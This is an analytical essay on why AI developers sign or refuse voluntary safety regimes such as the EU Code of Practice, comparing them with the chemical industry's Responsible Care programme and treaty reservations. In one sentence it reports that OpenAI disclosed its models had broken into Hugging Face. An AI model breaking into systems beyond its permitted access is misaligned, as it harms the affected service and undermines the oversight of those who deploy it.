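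Large firms, firms that mainly made chemicals, and well-known firms were all more likely to take part. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students whether they recognised a company's name or brands.) The reputation view predicts this, because these firms have the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But firms that polluted more than others in their branch were also more likely to take part, as were firms in the dirtier branches.

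Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not.

When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. King and Lenox were more confident that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other firms.

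### Adverse selection

King and Lenox attribute the dirty members to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the people its sponsor least wants. Health insurance, for example, appeals most to people who expect to fall ill. A dirty chemical firm had more to gain from Responsible Care than a clean one, because after an accident it could say that it had followed accepted practice. Outsiders could rarely tell dirty firms from clean ones, and nobody kept the dirty ones out. Once in, a dirty firm also had less reason to improve, which economists call moral hazard.

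Later research supports the poor result on pollution, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to separate the programme's effect from differences in the firms that joined. Firms that struggle to cut pollution might join to learn from others, which would make the programme look worse than it is, while firms that were going to cut pollution anyway might join for the credit, which would make it look better. To correct for this, the paper used factors that affect whether a firm joins but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant in question, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. It estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9 per cent more than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining cancelled out roughly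 four years of progress. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of its estimates and a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in a few.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that taking part did reduce accidents, by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. Another method gave a much smaller drop of 0.66 per 100 plants. Perhaps members worked hardest to prevent the failures that would embarrass the whole industry. Another Bhopal would have hurt all of them, while few people outside a plant's neighbourhood notice an extra ton of solvent. If AI developers behave the same way, their joint efforts should go mainly into preventing spectacular incidents, which is what the Forum concentrates on.

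The Seoul commitments are the AI regime most like early Responsible Care. Companies choose their own thresholds, report on themselves and can't be expelled, so a developer with a poor record can sign as easily as one with a good record. The Code should attract fewer developers with poor records, because the AI Office can ask questions and the Commission can issue fines. King and Lenox thought self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", and contrasted the chemical firms with the American nuclear industry, whose safety body had a government regulator behind it. King later added, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

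The comparison has limits. The study covered about 1,500 chemical firms, and a business student had never heard of most of them. There are perhaps a dozen leading AI developers, and journalists, researchers and rivals watch all of them closely, so joining a safety regime hides less about their conduct.

The Forum guards against adverse selection by checking applicants, but no outside body checks what they do after joining. Three of its founders now seem to want a stronger check. In September 2026, two months after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The body would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. According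 to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

The timing fits the reputation view well. Google had no comparable incident, but it would share in the damage from the other companies' incidents. FINRA works because most American brokers have to belong to it and a federal agency supervises it, and the plan as reported has neither feature. Stan reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight and dropped it only when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Without that oversight, the companies that most need discipline could stay away, and so far none of the reports lists Meta or xAI among the participants.

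### Meta and xAI

Meta passed the Forum's safety test in 2024 and refused the Code in 2025. If a stable safety culture had driven both decisions, Meta should have made the same choice each time.

Someone who holds this view can reply that Meta already did what the Forum asks but not what the Code asks, since the Forum has no copyright rules and sends no reports to a regulator. That is true, but if Meta had objected only to the copyright rules, it could have signed the Code's safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later. So either Meta's safety practices also fell short of that chapter, or Meta disliked having a regulator look at them. The second reason is like those Meta gave in public and has little to do with safety culture.

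A company's culture can also change with its leadership. Clegg, who had welcomed Forum membership, no longer ran global affairs when Joel Kaplan announced the refusal. By September 2026, Clegg was criticising self-regulation by AI companies. Perhaps Meta would have signed under him, but it stayed in the Forum under Kaplan, so the change of executive explains at most the refusal.

xAI is the reverse case, and in one respect it is the best evidence for the safety-culture view. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the Act and the Code "have a portion that promotes AI safety", while the copyright provisions "are clearly over-reach". xAI then signed only the safety portion, which is by far the longest chapter. A developer looking for the cheapest way to get its name on the list would have picked transparency.

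But xAI's practice doesn't match. The Future of Life Institute gave it an F in July 2026. Adverse selection is therefore a plausible reading, since a safety badge is most useful to a company whose safety people doubt. Staying out of the Forum fits that reading too, because signing a chapter of the Code takes a form and an authorised signature, while the Forum would want evidence that xAI's reviews can delay a release. The same facts also fit a company that cares about safety but doesn't want to join a club its competitors founded. The Forum could help settle this by publishing who has applied, but it has little reason to embarrass a company it might still want to admit.

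## How well each explanation fits the record

xAI isn't the only developer whose choices fit more than one explanation. One way to make the explanations compete is to turn each into a rule that answers yes or no for every developer, and then count the wrong answers.

- Under the sales rule, a developer signs the EU Code if it was selling AI models to European businesses when the Code came out in July 2025. This stands for the view that developers join when signing pays.
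- Under the home-government rule, a developer signs if its own government convened the regime or tolerated it. A government counts as tolerating a regime unless it has officially objected.
- Under the safety-record rule, a developer signs if it had already published a safety framework or joined the Frontier Model Forum. This leaves out concern for reputation, which has no simple yes-or-no measure.

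The rules are much cruder than the explanations behind them, since business sales are only one of the benefits a company might weigh. But a rule that allowed for everything a company might weigh would fit any decision, so it could not be tested against the record.

### Twelve developers and the Code

The table applies the rules to twelve of the eighteen developers compared earlier. It omits IBM because it is debatable whether IBM's documents on AI risk amount to a safety framework. It also omits every Chinese developer except Zhipu, because none of them has signed and their entries would partly repeat Zhipu's. In the three middle columns, "yes" means the rule predicts the developer would sign.

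| Developer | Sales rule | Home-government rule | Safety-record rule | Signed the Code | Rules that miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Home government |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Home government |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Home government |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Home government |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Home government |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
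| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Safety record |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | No | Safety record |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | One chapter, scored as no | Sales, safety record |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No | Sales, safety record |
| Apple | No | No | No | No | None |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | No | Home government |
| **Correct** | **10** | **6** | **8** | | |

Some of these entries are judgements. Meta, Apple and Zhipu get a "no" for sales because none of them did much business selling models to European companies in July 2025. Nvidia's entry is the least certain. It sells to businesses, but it earns its money from chips and publishes its language models for free. A strict reader would change its entry to "no", which would raise the sales rule's score to 11.

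Under the home-government rule, the American letter of April 2025 objecting to the draft Code counts as an official objection. Canada and China don't seem to have objected, so they count as tolerating the Code.

All six Forum members qualify under the safety-record rule. Cohere and Nvidia had published frameworks by early 2025, and xAI had published a draft. There is no sign that Mistral or Zhipu published a framework before the Code came out.

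xAI counts as not having signed, because it publicly turned down two of the three chapters. Counting it as a signatory would raise the sales rule to 11 and the safety-record rule to 9, and lower the home-government rule to 5. The order of the three stays the same.

Seven of the twelve developers signed, so guessing that every developer would sign gets seven right. The safety-record rule gets only eight right, and the home-government rule gets six.

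The sales rule does better than guessing. It predicts that Meta, Apple and Zhipu wouldn't sign, and none of them did. Of the 220 ways to pick three developers out of twelve, 10 contain only non-signatories, so a random pick would do as well about 4.5 per cent of the time. The safety-record rule predicts that Mistral, Apple and Zhipu wouldn't sign, and two of them didn't. A random pick would do at least that well in 80 of the 220 cases, or about 36 per cent of the time.

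These results depend on which developers are included, however. Adding IBM would give the sales rule another correct prediction. Adding the other five Chinese developers would give the safety-record rule up to five more correct predictions, since none of them signed and none was known for a safety framework. The sales rule would be wrong about at least Alibaba, and probably DeepSeek, which sells online access to its models in many countries. With those five included, the two rules would be about level, each correct for roughly 13 out of 17 developers.

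The home-government rule depends heavily on what "tolerates" means. If a government tolerates a regime whenever it doesn't punish companies for joining, then Washington seems to have tolerated the Code, and the rule predicts that every developer in the table signed, which is the same as guessing "yes" for everyone.

### The developers on which the rules disagree

The sales rule and the safety-record rule differ on only two of the twelve developers, Meta and Mistral. The sales rule is right about both, so it classifies two more developers correctly overall.

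Meta refused the Code despite its safety record, so such a record isn't enough to make a developer sign. The earlier EU AI Pact, which the European Commission launched in September 2024, was a set of light pledges to prepare for the AI Act, such as identifying high-risk systems and teaching staff about AI. According to Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact*, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the first to sign, but Meta and Apple were not. A Meta spokesperson didn't rule out joining later. The sales rule classifies all six companies correctly, but they are only the best-known names, so this isn't a full test of the rule.

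Meta stayed out of the Pact even though it asked for very little, so the burden of the Code can't be the only reason Meta stays off European lists of signatories. Nick Clegg still ran Meta's global affairs at the time, which makes it less likely that Meta would have signed the Code under him.

A Californian law has since provided a rough natural experiment. Since 1 January 2026, the state has required every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Meta presumably has to do this anyway, so that part of the Code should cost it less than before. It still hadn't signed by September 2026, so either the framework was never the expensive part or cost was not the main obstacle.

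**Mistral** signed the Code without a safety framework or Forum membership, which counts against the safety-record rule. It would be expected to sign under either of the other two rules, because its main market is Europe and its own authorities convened the Code, so its case doesn't help choose between them.

Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are the clearest cases against the home-government rule, because all five signed a text to which their government had objected. Google's case does little to show whether sales or safety better explains signing, because Google had both customers in Europe and a safety record.

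The home-government rule fails for Zhipu only because Beijing's silence is counted as tolerance. Zhipu would fit if Chinese companies took the silence as disapproval. Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies prefer a domestic text even when they have a choice. Zhang and colleagues report that the AIIA commitments were updated in July 2025, the month the Code came out, and that five Chinese companies that hadn't signed the first version signed the new one. No major Chinese developer signed the Code. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Chinese text doesn't involve reporting to a foreign regulator, and some of the five may have no models in Europe.

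Only the home-government rule fits **Nvidia**. This is weak support for the rule, since under it no American developer should have signed, and five did. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, which may better explain its refusal, but none of the rules takes that into account.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The accord that developers signed at the White House in September 2026 is a fair test of the explanations only for developers that had the chance to sign it. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), published before the lunch where the chief executives agreed to the accord, lists 31 people who had accepted invitations. Eight of the twelve developers had someone there: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Apple was not invited, according to *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法* (汤, 2026).

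Six of the eight signed. Amazon and Microsoft didn't, but the White House hadn't simply overlooked them. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, both came to the lunch.

All eight developers are American, and all eight had a framework or belonged to the Forum. The home-government rule and the safety-record rule therefore both predict that all eight would sign. Six did, so the accord can't distinguish between the two rules. The sales rule applies only if the word "European" is dropped, and it then predicts five of the eight correctly. It is wrong about Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest sellers of AI to businesses, which stayed out, and about Meta, which signed before it began selling Muse Wonder.

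Meta's signature is also weaker evidence for the home-government view than it first appears. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Stan adds that Zuckerberg was talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson and later circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win over the other guests. Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. If these accounts are right, Meta mostly signed its own proposal, with the White House as host.

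Meta and the other companies that signed the accord each agreed to partner with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether their controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). So Meta doesn't object to outside checks as such, but it may object to checks by a regulator or to rules that somebody else wrote.

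Five of the twelve developers signed the Paris Call: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. With the same entries as for the Code, the sales rule gets eight right and the safety-record rule six. The home-government rule gets five right, because Washington didn't object to the Call, so the rule predicts that all the American developers would sign.

A narrower version of the home-government rule, in which a developer signs only if its own government convened or signed the text, gets nine right on the Call, the best score of any rule. It still gets six right on the Code.

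| Regime | Developers | Sales rule | Home-government rule | Safety-record rule | Best single guess for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 12 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| White House accord | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Paris Call | 12 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 23 | 17 | 20 | 20 |

The wording of the two texts may also explain the pattern of signatures in Washington and Paris. The Paris text, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists verification among the urgent tasks. The White House accord leaves the companies to police themselves. A developer could object to one text but not the other, regardless of the host.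 This explanation is plausible for Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but less so for Google, which had signed the Code.

### Why the scores prove little

The 32 results in the table come from only twelve companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed all three texts, so if one shared feature explains their choices, it is counted six times. The same problem applies to Apple and Zhipu, which signed neither of the texts they could have signed. There are probably no more than twelve independent cases.

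Six of the seven full signatories in the table (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere) both sell to European businesses and had a safety record, so their signing doesn't show which of the two mattered.

A more serious weakness is that the rules came after the outcomes. The sales rule exists because many of the signatories turned out to be companies that sell to businesses, so it was always likely to fit that list. Even an arbitrary rule, that a developer signs if its name has at least six letters, gets 11 of the 12 right on the Code (Nvidia is the exception) and 24 of the 32 overall, one more than the sales rule. The sales rule is more credible because it has a plausible mechanism, which research on environmental programmes supports, but its score adds little evidence.

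Invitations also make developers look more loyal to their home governments than they are, because hosts tend to invite companies from their own country. The White House guest list included no one from Mistral, Cohere or Zhipu. Stanciuc reports that about 50 people joined the Paris discussions by video, but there is no public record of whom President Macron approached. Of the three texts, only the Code was open to every provider from the start, so its results deserve the most weight.

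There doesn't seem to be a published statistical study of which developers join AI safety regimes. The closest is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored how fully the sixteen companies that accepted the Biden White House's commitments had kept them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher.

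The companies that joined earliest were on the whole better at keeping their commitments, which mildly supports the safety-record view. But the White House chose whom to approach first, and it probably began with the leading developers, which also had the most staff to carry out the commitments. All sixteen companies signed, so the study has no holdouts to compare them with and can't show why a developer would refuse.

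A proper statistical test may not be possible yet. By a common rule of thumb, a regression on a yes-or-no outcome needs about ten cases of the rarer outcome for every factor. Only five of the twelve developers here are non-signatories, too few to test even one factor properly. King and Lenox, by contrast, had more than a hundred members of Responsible Care to compare with other chemical firms.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

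The most useful evidence will come from decisions that nobody has made yet, because people can write down beforehand what each explanation implies.

A revised Code would require every signatory to decide again whether to sign. If sales matter most, the companies with large European business customers would probably sign even if the text is stricter. If home governments matter most, a campaign by Washington against the new text would probably lead the American signatories to drop out together. If safety culture matters most, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably accept stricter safety rules more readily than Amazon or IBM, which have at least as much European business to protect.

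A second test could come from China. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to maintain frontier safety policies, their term for safety frameworks. If that happened, Zhipu and DeepSeek would have to write frameworks whatever their culture, and signing the Code would add less to their compliance costs. If cost is holding them back, some of them should sign. If none did, Beijing's attitude would look like the better explanation.

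Since California's law took effect, having a safety framework no longer shows that an American developer chose to write one. Measuring safety culture now takes evidence of something the law doesn't require, such as whether a company has delayed a release because of its own tests.

The Paris Call is still open to new endorsements. An American signature would test the home-government view in the same way as the G20 agreement that Britain wants, and might come sooner. If Google joined while Washington stayed out, Google's absence in November would look more like a matter of timing.

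Conveners could also easily help by publishing the names of the developers they invite. Without those names, outsiders can't tell whether Amazon and Google declined to sign the Paris Call or were never asked.

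## Whether signing part of a regime counts as joining it

The earlier test of the rival explanations covered twelve developers and counted xAI as a non-signatory of the Code, although it had accepted ten of the Code's twelve commitments. By contrast, when the first list came out, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, named xAI as a signatory alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Meta as the developer that had declined. The total of 29 signatories in *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* also seems to include xAI. The European Commission puts xAI in a separate category.

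### What xAI accepted and refused

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, the day before the first list appeared. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes its statement that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. Besides complaining about copyright, xAI described other requirements in the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

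xAI didn't name a copyright rule that it objected to. The likeliest candidates are the limits on collecting web pages, since any developer that trains on web text has to live with them. The other copyright measures are less demanding. The law firm Kennedys lists among them a clause in the model's acceptable use policy and a point of contact for complaints.

xAI's refusal to sign the transparency chapter is harder to explain. The chapter has only three measures, and much of the work in them is documentation that Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyway. If copyright had been the only problem, xAI could have signed the other two chapters. It may have disliked the deadline for answering companies that build on its models, or it may have wanted a simple public position of accepting only the safety chapter. Its statement fits the second explanation slightly better.

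The European Commission names 21 signatories on its page about the Code. It separately notes that xAI signed the safety chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means".

Bertuzzi also reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. xAI's case is hard to reconcile with that accusation, because xAI signed one chapter and publicly criticised the other two, and the Commission accepted its signature.

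### The rule on leaving out a chapter

A provider may opt out of any chapter of the Code. According to the European Commission, it then loses the Code's help in demonstrating compliance "in that respect" but keeps that help for the chapters it has signed.

If the AI Office asks how xAI deals with serious incidents, xAI can point to the Code's commitment on incident reporting, and the office can check whether the company has met it. If the office asks about copyright, xAI has to describe its own measures and argue that they satisfy Article 53, perhaps with a gap analysis.

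The Code splits its documentation rules between two chapters. According to AGORA's copy of the transparency chapter, the extra documentation for models with systemic risk falls under Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. xAI has therefore accepted the Code's rules for part of its documentation and refused them for the rest. An official reading the company's file on a Grok model would presumably judge some pages against the Code and others on their own merits.

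It is also unclear whether signing one chapter earns a company goodwill in cases about the others. In a safety case, xAI could reasonably ask for the lower fine the Commission may allow companies that carry out their commitments. It probably couldn't do so in a copyright case if the words "in that respect" apply to fines too.

The AI Act provides for partial signing, but of the opposite kind to xAI's, which covered only the safety chapter. Under Article 56(7), in the version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, providers whose models carry no systemic risk may limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53. They would sign the transparency and copyright chapters and leave out the safety chapter, though they can choose to sign it too.

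The Commission's list gives only company names, so some of the 21 "full signatories" may have accepted only two of the three chapters. Few people would call them partial signatories, because the chapter they left out doesn't apply to them, whereas all three apply to xAI.

Any signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission's answers to providers mention no notice period or penalty. They don't cover a full signatory that wants to drop one chapter, but since any provider can also sign at any time, nothing obvious would stop such a company from withdrawing and signing again with fewer chapters. The main consequence would be bad publicity.

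### The case for counting xAI as a participant

People who worry mainly about catastrophic risks have good reason to count xAI as having joined, because it signed the chapter on those risks. The drafters expected that chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 providers, so each signature represents about 7 to 20 per cent of the group.

xAI also promised a good deal. Besides reporting to the AI Office, it has to publish summaries of its safety framework and model reports where necessary. Kennedys notes that the framework should cover all of a signatory's models, including those still in development. The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum have no copyright rules at all, and nobody thinks less of their members for that. It would be odd to call Samsung a participant at Seoul, where it promised to publish a document and set its own thresholds, and refuse the word to a company that accepted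 ten commitments with a regulator reading the results.

xAI may not keep these promises, but that worry applies equally to the companies that signed everything, and it concerns what companies do after signing.

### The case against

A common standard is useful because everyone accepts the same terms, including the ones they dislike. If developers can choose which terms to accept, each will leave out those that would burden it most.

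Suppose one developer finds the Code's safety chapter the most expensive, another the copyright chapter, and a third the transparency chapter. Each signs only the other two, so the Commission can announce six of nine possible chapter signatures. But if each developer was already doing what its two chapters describe, the Code has changed nothing, because each chapter is missing the one developer whose behaviour it would have changed.

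Competitors also have a grievance. Google complained that parts of the Code departed from EU copyright law but still signed the copyright chapter. If customers and journalists list xAI alongside Google, as Bertuzzi did, xAI gets much of the credit while Google follows rules that xAI declined.

The argument works less well for xAI than for the imaginary developers, because xAI signed the part that looks more demanding. The safety chapter has 32 of the Code's 40 measures, and the European Commission identified the cybersecurity work as something signatories might need time to put in place. Signing a long chapter could still be easy for a company that doesn't intend to follow it. Article 55 had also already imposed the main safety duties, but Article 53 had done the same for copyright, so this doesn't explain why xAI accepted one chapter and refused the other.

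The argument is strongest as a criticism of the Code's design. Every signatory of the EU's earlier AI Pact made a set of core pledges, and more than half also accepted optional ones, according to EUbusiness. The Code has no shared core, so one developer could sign only the transparency chapter and another only the copyright chapter, and they would have no promise in common.

### Counting only the duties accepted

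The Commission counts each chapter separately. On this view, xAI is a signatory for safety and a holdout for transparency and copyright, and there is no further fact about whether it has "really" joined. This matches xAI's legal position, since it gets the easier route to showing compliance only for safety.

This answer is accurate, but it can make a company look more committed than it is. It describes xAI and a small developer with no systemic-risk model in the same way, by listing the chapters each accepted, although xAI refused duties that apply to it and the small developer accepted everything relevant. Adding whether the missing chapters apply to the company fixes this. With that addition, this answer seems the best of the three positions, and the other two answer narrower questions. xAI has joined the part of the regime that deals with severe risks, but it hasn't accepted the standard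 that Google and OpenAI accepted.

### What xAI scores under each count

The table compares xAI with Meta and with a hypothetical small developer that has no systemic-risk model and signs only the transparency and copyright chapters.

| Way of counting | xAI | Small developer, two chapters | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted any chapter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accepted every chapter that applies to it | No | Yes | No |
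| Chapters | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 of 3 |
| Commitments | 10 of 12 (83%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 0 of 12 |
| Measures | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0 of 40 |
| Legal duties the Code helps with | 4 of 7 (57%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 0 of 7 |

The seven legal duties are the four in Article 55 and three of the four in Article 53. The remaining Article 53 duty, the public summary of training content, falls outside the Code. The figure for xAI is slightly too low because the safety chapter also covers some of its documentation.

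The small developer ranks ahead of xAI by number of chapters, but xAI ranks far ahead by number of commitments. Both counts are valid, but they measure different things.

To find out which developers will deal with Brussels at all, it makes sense to count any signature, which puts xAI among the signatories. A stricter count that requires signing every chapter is better for testing why developers refuse, because an explanation of xAI's behaviour has to account for the two chapters it publicly turned down. The test on twelve developers therefore scored xAI as a "no".

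For legal purposes, signing is best assessed chapter by chapter. xAI signed one chapter of three, but this doesn't give it a third of the benefits, because those depend on which chapter it signed.

Counting commitments or measures gives a rough idea of how much a company has promised, but the result depends heavily on how the drafters divided the text. Three of the four drafting groups worked on safety, which may partly explain why that chapter has so many commitments. Identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable are three commitments, but they are also steps in one assessment. Merging them would give xAI 8 out of 10. If the drafters had instead made each of the five copyright measures a commitment, xAI would have 10 out of 16, or 63 per cent. It is therefore safe to say that xAI accepted most of the Code, but the figure of 83 per cent is too precise.

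The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A signatory with such a model could accept all ten safety commitments and be bound in practice by nine.

For readers interested only in severe risks, it makes sense to count the safety chapter alone. xAI signed all ten of that chapter's commitments, as did OpenAI and Anthropic.

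The choice matters much less for the group as a whole. The table of who joined which regime covers eighteen developers, six more than the test of the explanations. Eight of the eighteen (44 per cent) accepted the whole Code, and adding xAI makes nine (50 per cent). Developers accepted 25 of the 54 chapters (46 per cent) and 106 of the 216 commitments (49 per cent), counting each chapter and commitment once per developer.

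### Reservations to treaties

International lawyers have argued about the same problem for much longer, in the case of treaty reservations. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of certain provisions for itself. Fewer states join a treaty that allows no reservations, but joining means little if every reservation is allowed.

The International Court of Justice considered this question in 1951, when several states had joined the Genocide Convention with reservations that others rejected. By seven votes to five, it advised that a state could still be a party if its reservation was compatible with the object and purpose of the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 adopted that test in Article 19. It also lets a treaty prohibit reservations or permit only specified ones.

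xAI would probably pass this test, which depends on what the Code is for. The Code's stated objectives, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces them, refer to providers who choose to rely on it. Its three chapters also work separately, so the safety chapter still works without copyright commitments from xAI. However, the objectives include guiding providers on how to show compliance with both Article 53 and Article 55. Read literally, this makes xAI's exclusion of everything to do with one of those articles look like a serious defect. A company that signed only the transparency chapter while building the most dangerous models would have a much weaker case than xAI.

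Article 17 of the Vienna Convention fits partial signing better than the rules on reservations do. Under it, a state can consent to only part of a treaty if the treaty permits this or the other parties agree. The Code permits partial signing, so xAI's signature is valid for the part it accepted. Some treaties that allow partial consent set a minimum. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 began with three protocols, and a state had to accept at least two of them to join. Under a similar rule for the Code, xAI would have had to accept the transparency or copyright chapter as well to be listed as a signatory.

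A valid treaty reservation frees a state from the obligation itself, but xAI's opt-out frees it only from the Code's way of meeting the obligation. Article 53 still requires xAI to have a copyright policy and keep documentation. The opt-out therefore harms the common standard much less than a reservation would. A partial signature at Seoul would be more like a true reservation, because no law would cover what the company left out.

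Treaties also have checks that the Code lacks. A reservation is usually reciprocal, so if one state excludes a clause, the others needn't apply that clause to it. They can also object to the reservation, and even refuse to treat the treaty as in force with the reserving state. Signatories of the Code owe each other nothing, so Google can't respond to xAI by suspending its copyright commitments towards xAI. The AI Office also doesn't assess whether an opt-out defeats the Code's purpose. Human rights treaties are a closer parallel, because states owe those duties to the people in their territory and gain little by withholding them from each other. In the Code, losing the easier route takes the place of these checks.

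### Whether others have copied xAI

No later signatory is known to have signed a single chapter as xAI did, which suggests that partial signing did not spread. The four names that appeared after August 2025 all went onto the European Commission's main list. None of the eight companies that disappeared from the list in 2026 reappeared as the signatory of one chapter. In September 2026, xAI was still the only company listed in a separate sentence.

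The four newcomers are poor evidence, however. Most or all of them are too small for the safety chapter to apply, so they had no reason to sign only that chapter, as xAI did. If they signed only the other two chapters, the list wouldn't show it.

The large signatories are a better test, because they could have dropped a chapter. Google had complained about copyright and trade secrets. Nanna-Louize Linde, Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, confirmed that Microsoft would sign but wrote that the AI Act "would benefit from simplification", TechInformed reported. Google announced its decision a day before xAI, so it couldn't have followed xAI's example at the time. But Google and Microsoft have since had more than a year to do so, and both were still full signatories a month after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

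The option to sign single chapters also didn't bring in the developers that had stayed out. Meta didn't follow xAI's example, and neither Nvidia nor the Chinese developers started with the short transparency chapter. If xAI would otherwise have signed nothing, which its complaints about copyright make likely, the option has added one signature to the safety chapter and removed none from the other two, as far as the list shows.

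This is a small sample, and a signatory that wanted to drop a chapter would currently have to do so publicly. A revised Code would make this easier, because a company could quietly leave out a chapter when signing the new text, without withdrawing from anything. If partial signing spreads, it will probably happen then.

The European Commission's 2026 code on AI-generated content still lets organisations sign just one part. The code has one section for providers of AI systems and one for businesses that use them. An organisation may sign either section alone but can't pick individual commitments, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). By 18 November the Commission had counted 266 signatory organisations. The providers' section had 103 signatories and the users' section had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both and 210,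 or 79 per cent, had signed only one.

Most of those 210 probably aren't avoiding anything, because the sections correspond to different roles. A newspaper that publishes AI-generated pictures has no use for the rules on building an image generator. Partial signing can therefore be routine and harmless when the parts match what each signatory does, but these figures don't show what happens when the parts are subjects that all apply to the same company, as they are for xAI under the Code.

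xAI is in neither section. It nevertheless announced that it would add hidden watermarks to Grok's text from 7 November to meet the AI Act, according to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), so a missing signature doesn't always mean that a company ignores the duty behind it.

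## Whether signatories behave differently from holdouts

Seven researchers, including Stuart Russell, graded nine AI developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* in summer 2026. Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code, came fourth, up from sixth in the previous edition in winter 2025. xAI, which signed only the Code's safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh.

This wouldn't surprise sceptics of voluntary regimes, who think outsiders can learn nothing from a signature that nobody checks, because a company can sign without changing what it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and that publishing more documents would not be enough, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A promise could even do harm if it makes a company appear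 to be acting when it has changed nothing.

Defenders answer that a signature gives outsiders a standard to hold the developer to, even if the developer breaks its promise. Outsiders can cite the Seoul commitments when they ask a signatory for its safety framework, but not when they ask DeepSeek, which did not sign.

Both sides could be right, since a promise might help critics without changing what a company does. To find out whether signing changes behavior, one would compare what signatories do with what they did before signing and with what similar companies that never signed do. The available evidence makes each comparison to a limited extent, and none of it makes both well.

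### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, is the most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their promises. It broke the eight commitments that the Biden White House had collected into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment to research societal risks, for example, became four indicators, one of which was whether the company takes steps to protect children. Each of the sixteen signatories got a point for every indicator that it had met according to its own documents published by the end of 2024, but not according to leaks or news reports.

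The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

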